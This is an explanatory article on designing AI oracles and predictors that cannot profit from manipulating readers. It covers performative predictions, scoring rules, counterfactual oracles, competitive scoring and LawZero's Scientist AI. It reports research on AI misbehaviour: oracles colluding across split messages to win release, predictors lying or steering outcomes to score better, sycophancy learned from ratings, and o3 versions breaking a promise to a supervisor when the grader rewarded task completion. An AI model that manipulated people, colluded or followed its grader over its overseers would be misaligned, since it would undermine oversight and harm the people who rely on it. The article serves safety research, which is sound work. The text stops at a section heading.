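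A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list $L$ of answers that people have already judged safe. For example, $L$ might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which one's shares will do best next week. Another way to build the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no.

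By the $\log_2 n$ limit on a choice from a list, a yes or no conveys one bit. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a reply of 500 tokens can convey up to

$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible 500-token replies. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, $10^{500}$ would remain, so a reply could carry up to about 1,660 bits. People can consider both answers to a yes/no question before they ask it, but they can't consider every possible paragraph in advance.

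The persuasion experiments give some support to this idea. The AI lost its lead over debaters when it had to write short messages slowly, and Jones and colleagues found that a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A" persuaded people much less than a conversation did. However, a bare answer leaves out reasons an expert could check. Reasons don't always help, because people can find a misleading explanation more convincing than an accurate one, according to earlier research cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

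Even a one-bit answer can do great harm if people will take a dangerous action based on it. For example, a wrong "yes" to "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" could be disastrous. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers only prevents it from introducing a plan or an argument of its own.

Safe answers can also become unsafe in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust any message of up to five bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from a list of $2^5 = 32$ messages, but the reader receives a pair from $L \times L$:

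$$32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$$

People have checked the 32 messages individually, but not the 1,024 pairs they can form. If two messages that look safe on their own form a ten-bit message that would persuade people to release both oracles, each oracle has a reason to send its half, since both would gain from the release.

Combinations can cause harm even without such a motive. Suppose $L$ is a list of 32 ordinary cleaning products. One program recommends bleach for a stain, and another, answering separately, recommends an ammonia cleaner. Mixed together, the two produce a toxic gas. The same problem arises when one oracle answers a series of questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require its reward to depend only on the next answer.

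When two oracles each give half of a ten-bit answer, the safe procedure is to check the first five bits, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. People must be able to tell whether the first half is right without seeing the other half, so the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle break into small parts that people can verify one at a time. The best questions also have answers that stay the same after people hear them.

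## Answers that change the events they predict

The answers to many important questions can change the events they predict. If a trusted newspaper reports that a bank will probably collapse, customers withdraw their money and a collapse becomes more likely. A prediction is performative if people's knowledge of it changes the probability of the predicted event. The program that computes such a prediction can still be a pure function.

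The bank forecast is self-fulfilling. A forecast of heavy traffic can be self-negating, because drivers who hear it may stay at home. Either kind can make a forecaster's record misleading. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) discusses palliative care, which hospitals want to give to patients who would die even with treatment aimed at a cure. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient would die even with that treatment, and the doctors stop it. The patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records.

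### Predictions that stay true after people hear them

Let $g(p)$ be the probability of an event after an oracle announces the probability $p$. The announcement is self-consistent if

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{the oracle announces } p) = g(p) = p$$

A question can have one self-consistent answer, several or none.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with one. It concerns a company's profit, so the profit after the announcement has to equal the announced profit. Investors and customers react to the forecast, and the actual profit is 70% of what the company would have made without a forecast plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 makes itself wrong:

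$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

If announcing a profit forecast of $x$ leads to a profit of $4.2 + 0.6x$, then announcing 7.8 would lead to a profit of 8.88. The self-consistent forecast solves $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$, which gives $x = 10.5$. A forecaster who kept replacing the forecast with the profit it would produce would approach 10.5, since each revision removes 40% of the remaining gap.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a question with several. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer brings in money and effort, while a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig supplies a formula for the reaction, which gives these values:

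| Announced probability of success | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, but 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announced slightly less than 0.8 and kept updating, its answers would fall to 0.1, and if it announced slightly more, they would rise to 0.9.

The startup will probably fail if an oracle puts its chance of success at 0.1, and probably succeed if the oracle puts it at 0.9, so either prediction would be accurate. Nothing in the founder's question determines which answer to give, so even a system that only makes accurate predictions may have to choose among outcomes.

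Economists argued for decades about whether self-consistent forecasts exist. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and the team of Grunberg and Modigliani proved that self-consistent forecasts exist if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. For a single probability, this follows because $g(0)$ can't be below 0 and $g(1)$ can't be above 1, so if $g$ has no jumps, $g(p) = p$ for some $p$.

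If reactions to a prediction change abruptly at a threshold, there may be no prediction that stays accurate once people act on it. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and 20% die, but if it predicts 20%, they don't get it and 90% die.

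Perdomo proves that a computer can still efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups, if the forecaster may randomize. In Hudson's hospital, a model could announce 70% for five patients in seven and slightly more for the other two. The death rate would be 90% in the first group and 20% in the second, or 70% overall. These forecasts would pass a check of average accuracy, although extra care for everyone would have cut the death rate to 20%. Perdomo concludes more generally that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still have the worst possible accuracy score.

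### What accuracy scores reward

Developers who want an honest oracle might reward it for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual belief, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. One common rule charges a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. When the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

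$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures the forecaster's error. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls to zero when the outcome is certain. An ordinary forecaster can't change $q$, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to report $p = q$. But a performative forecast affects the event, so $q = g(p)$ and the forecaster can also reduce the penalty by making the event more predictable.

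In the startup example, the self-consistent answers 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected penalty of 0.09. An oracle that announces 0 produces a success rate of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.05, and announcing 1 gives the same penalty. The two best-scoring answers are thus certain failure and certain success, and both are false. The score also doesn't favor the one that helps the founder.

In the hospital example, a forecast of exactly 70% scores best. It doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of the patients die and the expected penalty is 0.13. Any higher forecast triggers the care and has an expected penalty of at least 0.41, because most of the patients survive. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and leads to more deaths.

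*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such cases are typical. It proves that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In 948 randomly generated examples with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The examples were simple simulations, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem elsewhere.

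For questions with two outcomes, scoring rules can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules are impractical because a human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for a probability near 2/3 and a few cents for one near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

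Even a rule that produced nearly self-consistent answers would favor some of them over others. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A proper scoring rule always gives one of the extremes a better score than 60%, and that could be 90%, which would probably ruin the bank. Hudson notes that in the worst case, a reward for predictability could threaten human survival, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

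These incentives matter only if some process searches for the best-scoring answer. Hudson suggests that a model might learn to do this itself, or that competition might favor the companies whose oracles have the best records. Simply retraining a model on the latest outcomes works differently. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that each round then treats the last outcome as fixed and fits the next forecast to it:

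$$p_{t+1} = g(p_t)$$

For the company, this process leads to 10.5. For the startup, a first forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.85 leads to 0.9. The first forecast therefore determines what happens to the founder, although retraining itself doesn't favor predictable outcomes.

In the hospital example, the predictions never settle. When the model predicts a 90% risk of death, the patients get extra care and most survive. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so the next patients don't get the extra care. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

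### An oracle scored only on hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that can't improve its score by influencing readers. They call it a counterfactual oracle, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. The chance of hiding it is small.
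3. If the draw hides the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $S$ a proper scoring rule, the reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $E$ is the event that the answer stays hidden, and $I_E$ is 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore

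$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F, o) \mid E]$$

When the answer is hidden, nobody can react to it, so $F$ doesn't depend on $o$. The scoring rule then works as intended, and the best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average result when nobody reads the answer. A message that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would get no reward, because the reward is zero whenever people can read the message.

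The oracle answers 6 for the company that would make a profit of 6 without a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. The network learned to predict these profits, so its error on hidden answers fell to zero during training. Its error on published answers stayed above zero because publishing them raised the profits.

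The design requires an automatic scorer that is impossible to manipulate, and a result for it to score. A question such as "will this treatment work?" is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Training can also be slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers, which might be one in a hundred.

People must also really go without the answer. If they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first one has to predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue in a forum post that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule, if two companies each had a counterfactual oracle and published forecasts of the same thing. Suppose both forecast the profit in the example. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people read the other's, so their answers $x_1$ and $x_2$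 satisfy

$$x_1 = 4.2 + 0.6x_2, \qquad x_2 = 4.2 + 0.6x_1$$

The solution is 10.5 for both, which is the self-consistent forecast the design was meant to avoid. For a question like the founder's, two such oracles could settle on any of the self-consistent answers.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), the answer is hidden only inside the oracle's model of the world. The oracle chooses the answer that would be most accurate if people saw a blank screen, then displays it to real users, so none of them has to go without an answer. But the oracle may never have observed how people react to a blank screen, so there is less evidence that its predictions are right. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people had asked about something else.

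### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig objects that counterfactual answers describe a situation the reader isn't in. Anyone who asks the question expects to read the answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn reads "6", but the company will earn 7.8.

The objection is convincing when people want to know what will happen, but less so when they are deciding whether to prevent it. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient extra care needs to know that the patient has a 90% risk of death without it. Holtman makes a similar point about warnings, which people want to be self-negating. A forecast of the flood damage that would occur if nobody prepared is useful because it leads people to prepare.

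For readers who want to know what will happen, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. The aim is to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers, while accepting that any answer will influence people. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set $C$. Readers may narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so Heitzig requires

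$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

The set contains exactly the probabilities that can result from the different ways readers narrow the answer. One of the subsets is the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer. The baseline is the probability that results from a refusal.

Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle must always report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one such set is contained in all the others. The theorem applies because adding values to $C$ can only add to the ways readers can narrow the answer. This is true even if readers' reactions change abruptly. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

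To find the set, the oracle starts with nothing and keeps adding the results of possible reactions. The startup has a baseline of 0.4:

1. Refusing to answer leads to 0.4, so the set begins as {0.4}.
2. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, so the set becomes {0.31, 0.4}.
3. Readers could now adopt 0.31, which leads to 0.23, or keep both values, which leads to 0.27. The set becomes {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.4}.

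On a fine grid of probabilities, the final set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9, although both are self-consistent, because the baseline lies below the tipping point at 0.8 and the process drifts down. Heitzig offers a more even-handed rule that starts with the baseline and every self-consistent single answer. This rule gives a range from 0.10 to 0.90, which omits nothing important but gives the founder very little information.

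The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only an unbroken range and reactions meet certain conditions. The reaction $g$ must have no jumps, and a higher announced probability must never lead to a lower result. Announcing a range must also never lead to a result outside the results of announcing its individual values. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent range then runs from the baseline $a$ to $p^*$, the value that repeated updating from the baseline approaches:

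$$[\min(a, p^*),\ \max(a, p^*)]$$

Heitzig's startup example does not meet the last condition, because a vague answer unsettles the founder and moves the result toward 0.4. If the example did meet it, the oracle would report a range of 0.1 to 0.4. Under the same conditions, a forecast for the company would range from 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 10.5, the self-consistent answer.

The rule removes the oracle's choice, but the designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. The baseline matters even more. If the startup's probability after a refusal to answer were 0.85 instead of 0.4, the simple range would run from 0.85 to 0.9. The oracle also has to estimate reactions to many sets it will never announce, and only its estimate for the announced set can be checked against outcomes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. A system that could bias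 those estimates could still steer the answer, even though a fixed rule selects it.

### Predictors that compete

Another way to avoid performative predictions is to ask for a separate prediction for each possible decision. A doctor could ask for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. If the forecast affects the patient only through this decision, each answer stays true after the doctor hears it.

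Only one of these predictions can be tested, however, because the doctor makes only one decision. Hudson explains the resulting problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. One plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports both chances honestly, the decision maker picks the better plan and the expected score is

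$$0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$$

If the predictor instead claims that the better plan has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the other one. The predictor was honest about that plan, so its expected score is

$$0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75 \approx -0.56$$

A predictor can improve its score by lying about the better plan so that the decision maker picks the worse one. The worse plan's failure is easier to predict, and nobody tests the false claim because the better plan is never tried. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single predictor and the decision maker always picks the plan that looks best.

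Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one against the others. With two, predictor 1 receives

$$S_1 = s(p_1, q) - s(p_2, q)$$

where $s$ is a proper scoring rule, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two forecasts for the chosen plan, and $q$ is its true probability of success. Predictor 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If both are honest, both get zero whichever plan the decision maker picks, so neither gains from a more predictable outcome.

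Suppose predictor 1 again reports 20% for the better plan, while predictor 2 reports its honest forecast of 50%. In one version of the design, the decision maker uses the more favorable forecast for each plan, and so picks the better plan. Predictor 1's expected score before the comparison is about −0.92, against −0.69 for predictor 2, so it loses by about 0.22 on average. If both predictors reported 20%, the decision maker would pick the worse plan and both would get zero. Either one could then gain about 0.22 by reporting 50% instead. The general theorem is that whenever no predictor can do better by changing its report, the decision maker picks the best plan and the forecasts for that plan are honest.

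*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the usual way learned to steer the simulated user toward predictable actions. They became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's results kept rising. Competitive scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

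The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, while real predictors may have different information. Hudson's experiments with models that disagreed slightly gave similar results, but only in this toy world.

The list of decisions must also be detailed enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks about nearby restaurants without specifying the dishes. A predictor could say the meal will be disappointing, which leads the professor to order something cheap and makes the prediction come true. Public forecasts are harder still, because asking the founder's question this way would require listing what every investor might do after reading the answer.

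### Influence, choice and incentive

| Design | Can a published answer still change events? | What determines the answer when several would come true? | Does steering people improve the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy score | yes | the score | yes |
| Repeated retraining | yes | the first forecast | no |
| Counterfactual oracle | yes | what would happen if nobody read it | no, if hidden answers stay hidden |
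| Set of probabilities | yes | a fixed rule and the baseline | no, if training ignores which set the rule selects |
| Competing predictors | through the decision | the decision maker's preferences | no, under the theorem's assumptions |

Neither these designs nor the low-bandwidth oracle stops people from reacting to what they read. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 6 still raises the company's profit to 7.8, although the oracle gains nothing from the increase.

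Removing the incentive to manipulate readers matters most for a system capable of searching for answers whose consequences benefit it. If the system can't gain from a reader's reaction, it has no reason to look for a manipulative message. The argument that a design removes this incentive is clearest for the counterfactual oracle, which relies on a random draw and an isolated scorer rather than on the system's honesty. The design is fragile, however, because a second oracle can bring the incentive back.

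Removing a system's choice among answers solves a different problem from removing its incentive to steer. A system without that incentive still has to give the founder some answer, and an arbitrary feature of its code could determine whether her startup survives. A fixed rule lets people examine in advance how the system will answer in such cases, but it doesn't ensure a good result. In Heitzig's example, the smallest set contains only discouraging numbers, and investors who read it may well leave.

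People may therefore prefer to keep control of the choice among self-consistent answers and make it openly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scientist AI design in which a separate program makes this choice by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm.

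## Training that rewards or ignores the consequences of answers

A model call computes a pure function, $y = F(w, x, r)$, whatever its weights $w$ are, so an engineer can't infer from its purity how training produced those weights. Training may have favored them because of how the resulting answers affected people.

### Two models that only return text

Suppose a company builds two chatbots without tools. It trains the imitation model on a fixed collection of text, adjusting the weights to make each recorded continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ more probable:

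$$\max_w \sum_{(x,\,y)\text{ in the data}} \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

The approval model starts the same way. The company then has it write replies, asks readers to rate them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. If $D(y)$ is again what a reader does after reading $y$, and $u$ turns that reaction into a score, the extra training aims for

$$\max_w \ \mathbb{E}\left[u(D(y))\right] \quad \text{with } y = F(w, x, r)$$

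The reader's reaction $D(y)$ appears only in the approval model's formula. If readers rate praise above criticism, training on approval makes the model more likely to praise a weak business plan, even if nobody at the company wanted it to flatter people. Yet both finished chatbots are pure functions with no direct effects, and a sandbox or a type checker would treat them alike. Companies often train another model to predict the ratings and use its scores instead, but those scores still estimate how people will react.

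Readers' approval can be a good guide to whether an answer is right when they can check it. For example, a programmer who runs suggested code will rate it higher if it works. Approval is less reliable when readers can't tell whether an answer is right, or when they like it for some other reason.

Such selection also partly shapes the imitation model, because people wrote much of its training data to sell, persuade or impress. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI designs, argues that models can pick up goals by imitating such writing, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens those goals. It calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. The imitation model may therefore write a manipulative sales pitch, but its training never favored pitches because they worked on the model's own readers.

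### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

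They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table compares participants who got endorsement with those who got criticism.

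| | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly they felt in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but didn't measurably weaken these effects.

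Despite these effects, participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again. Training a model on such ratings would favor flattery.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. They also measured people's intentions, not what they later did. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings to see whether it became more flattering. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, describes the link between sycophancy and training on human feedback as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because imitating human writing alone would not obviously make models more agreeable than human advisers, although people who give advice online may be harsher than most writers.

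### Learning what the grader rewards

Developers also train models with automatic graders, such as programs that test whether code works. Praise doesn't affect these graders' scores, but a model may still learn to do whatever earns a high score instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

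Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same. The researchers told the two apart by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

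Describing only the grader's wishes wouldn't have been enough, because a helpful model might infer that its users wanted the same thing. The researchers therefore always set the grader against someone else and measured

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$. The difference is positive if the model sides with the grader.

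In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run for capabilities that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
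|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before training on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after training on documents about task completion, so those documents changed little. Documents about honesty nearly stopped the behavior. A second test, which tempted models to falsify reports, had similar results.

The researchers also used harmless choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Across four stages of training and 14 kinds of coding task, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its behavior changed much less over training when the documents set two of those three against each other instead. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that later versions just absorb documents better. But the trend varied between tasks, and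 the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tasks. They also tested models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift toward the grader on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

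The tested o3 versions had no safety training, so these figures don't measure how often a released product breaks promises. But a tester who tried the late version after it had learned that the grader rewards honesty would see it keep its promise 91% of the time, and could easily miss how much that behavior depended on the grader.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero is trying to build a system whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, start from three components of agency:

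- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess engine prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

They want a highly intelligent system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. They argue that removing any one of these three properties greatly reduces the danger, and that even an intelligent system with goals "cannot affect the world" if it has no affordances.

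That claim is true only if nobody can consult the system. Answering is itself an affordance, as their example of the scale shows. A scale can only display a number, but a nurse may use that number to set a dose. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* concedes that even a pure predictor might influence the world if it has a channel for doing so.

The design does narrow that channel. Its central Predictor takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability, such as 0.05. Rounded to two decimal places, the answer is one of 101 values and conveys less than 7 bits, compared with thousands for a chatbot's reply. However, the full system can also show the statements it used in its reasoning, which gives it much more opportunity to influence a reader. The safety argument therefore can't rely on limited affordances alone and depends mostly on removing goals.

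### Labeling who said what

LawZero's first measure against unwanted goals is to change the training data. In a process it calls contextualization, software records direct measurements, program outputs and proved results as facts, and everything else as something a particular source said at a particular time. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it.

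The Predictor then estimates separately whether a recorded claim is true. If someone filled the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the claim. A Predictor trained on labeled data would treat the pages mainly as evidence about the people who wrote them. Likewise, it would treat an advertisement as evidence about the seller, not as a style to copy.

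This could leave the Predictor with little practice at judging facts, since most text outside science and mathematics consists of claims. Bengio and colleagues, who develop the formal argument for the design, reply that training must also make the Predictor estimate whether each claim in a record is true. They expect facts to explain the data better than a separate explanation for every speaker would, as when one fact about a chemical explains what hundreds of chemists wrote about it. This is plausible for chemistry, but less so for subjects where many people repeat the same mistake and few have measured anything.

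### Consequence-invariant training

The second measure restricts how developers may choose the weights. No part of training may reward, penalize or rank a predictor because of what its answers cause, or are likely to cause, in the world. This rules out training on users' approval. It also rules out selecting among saved versions by publishing forecasts from each and keeping the one whose forecasts came true.

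The Predictor must still be able to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, it gets questions such as "If you answered $q$, how likely would this event be?" for different values of $q$. Its score depends on how well its answers fit the fixed data, never on whether an outcome is desirable. If developers later observe what its answers caused, they may add those observations to the data for a new training run.

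To define this exactly, Bengio and colleagues consider ways of swapping possible futures. An allowed swap $\sigma$ leaves the past alone and exchanges only futures that were equally probable before training. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the predicted probability of $y$ given $x$, and let $\sigma x$ and $\sigma y$ be the same statements after the swap. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every allowed } \sigma$$

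Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers every question as $Q$ would answer its swapped version. Training is consequence-invariant if its objective $J$ and its steps treat the two alike:

$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q), \qquad \nu(\sigma Q' \mid \sigma Q) = \nu(Q' \mid Q)$$

Here $\nu(Q' \mid Q)$ is the probability that a training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. The requirement applies to the training, not to each intermediate predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident.

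In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. People's reactions to the Predictor's forecast make any announced probability of "up" between 1/4 and 3/4 come true. The Predictor could then announce 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above 10. Every forecast would be accurate, but together they would steer the number toward 10.

Swapping up with down, and each number $z$ with $-z$, turns this predictor into one that steers toward −10. Both are equally accurate, so an objective that prefers the first must care where the number ends up, and it fails the condition $J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)$. A consequence-invariant predictor would have to satisfy

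$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z)$$

The steering predictor outputs 3/4 at both 5 and −5, so it violates the condition. But a predictor that steers toward 0 outputs 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5, which satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. How much the definition rules out depends on how many such swaps the real world allows, which they have not analyzed.

### What the theorem establishes

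The separate program that surrounds the Predictor and chooses among self-consistent answers also includes a guardrail. Before an answer is released, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

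The guardrail depends on an honest Predictor, because a dishonest one could underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

They sort possible predictors into narrow bands by their training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let $C$ be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. At every step of training,

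$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the conclusion is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that $C$ and $R$ are small. For $R$, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If each misjudgment had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be

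$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates slow psychological harm might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and that flaw could be fairly common. They recognize that harmful errors could be far less rare than they estimate if those errors coincide with common ones.

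For $C$, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal toward the dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident, if those predictors shared some feature that it rewards for other reasons. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice.

The argument also assumes that the ideal predictor, which draws the best conclusions from the data, is itself safe behind the guardrail. It assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictor's conclusions, and that designers specified the right harm. "Dangerous" means dangerous according to the ideal predictor, so the theorem doesn't cover a hazard that there is no reason to suspect from the data.

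LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It excludes three important sources of harm:

- **Misuse.** A person could ask honest questions and use the answers to hurt someone.
- **Honest error.** The Predictor could be wrong because it had too little data or computing power.
- **Agents built on the Predictor.** Tallinn's "master" program, which asks a harmless predictor what to do and then does it, would fall outside the theorem.

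The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time. Two counterfactual oracles can undo each other's protection, and nobody has shown that several Scientist AIs would avoid a similar problem.

### Three objections

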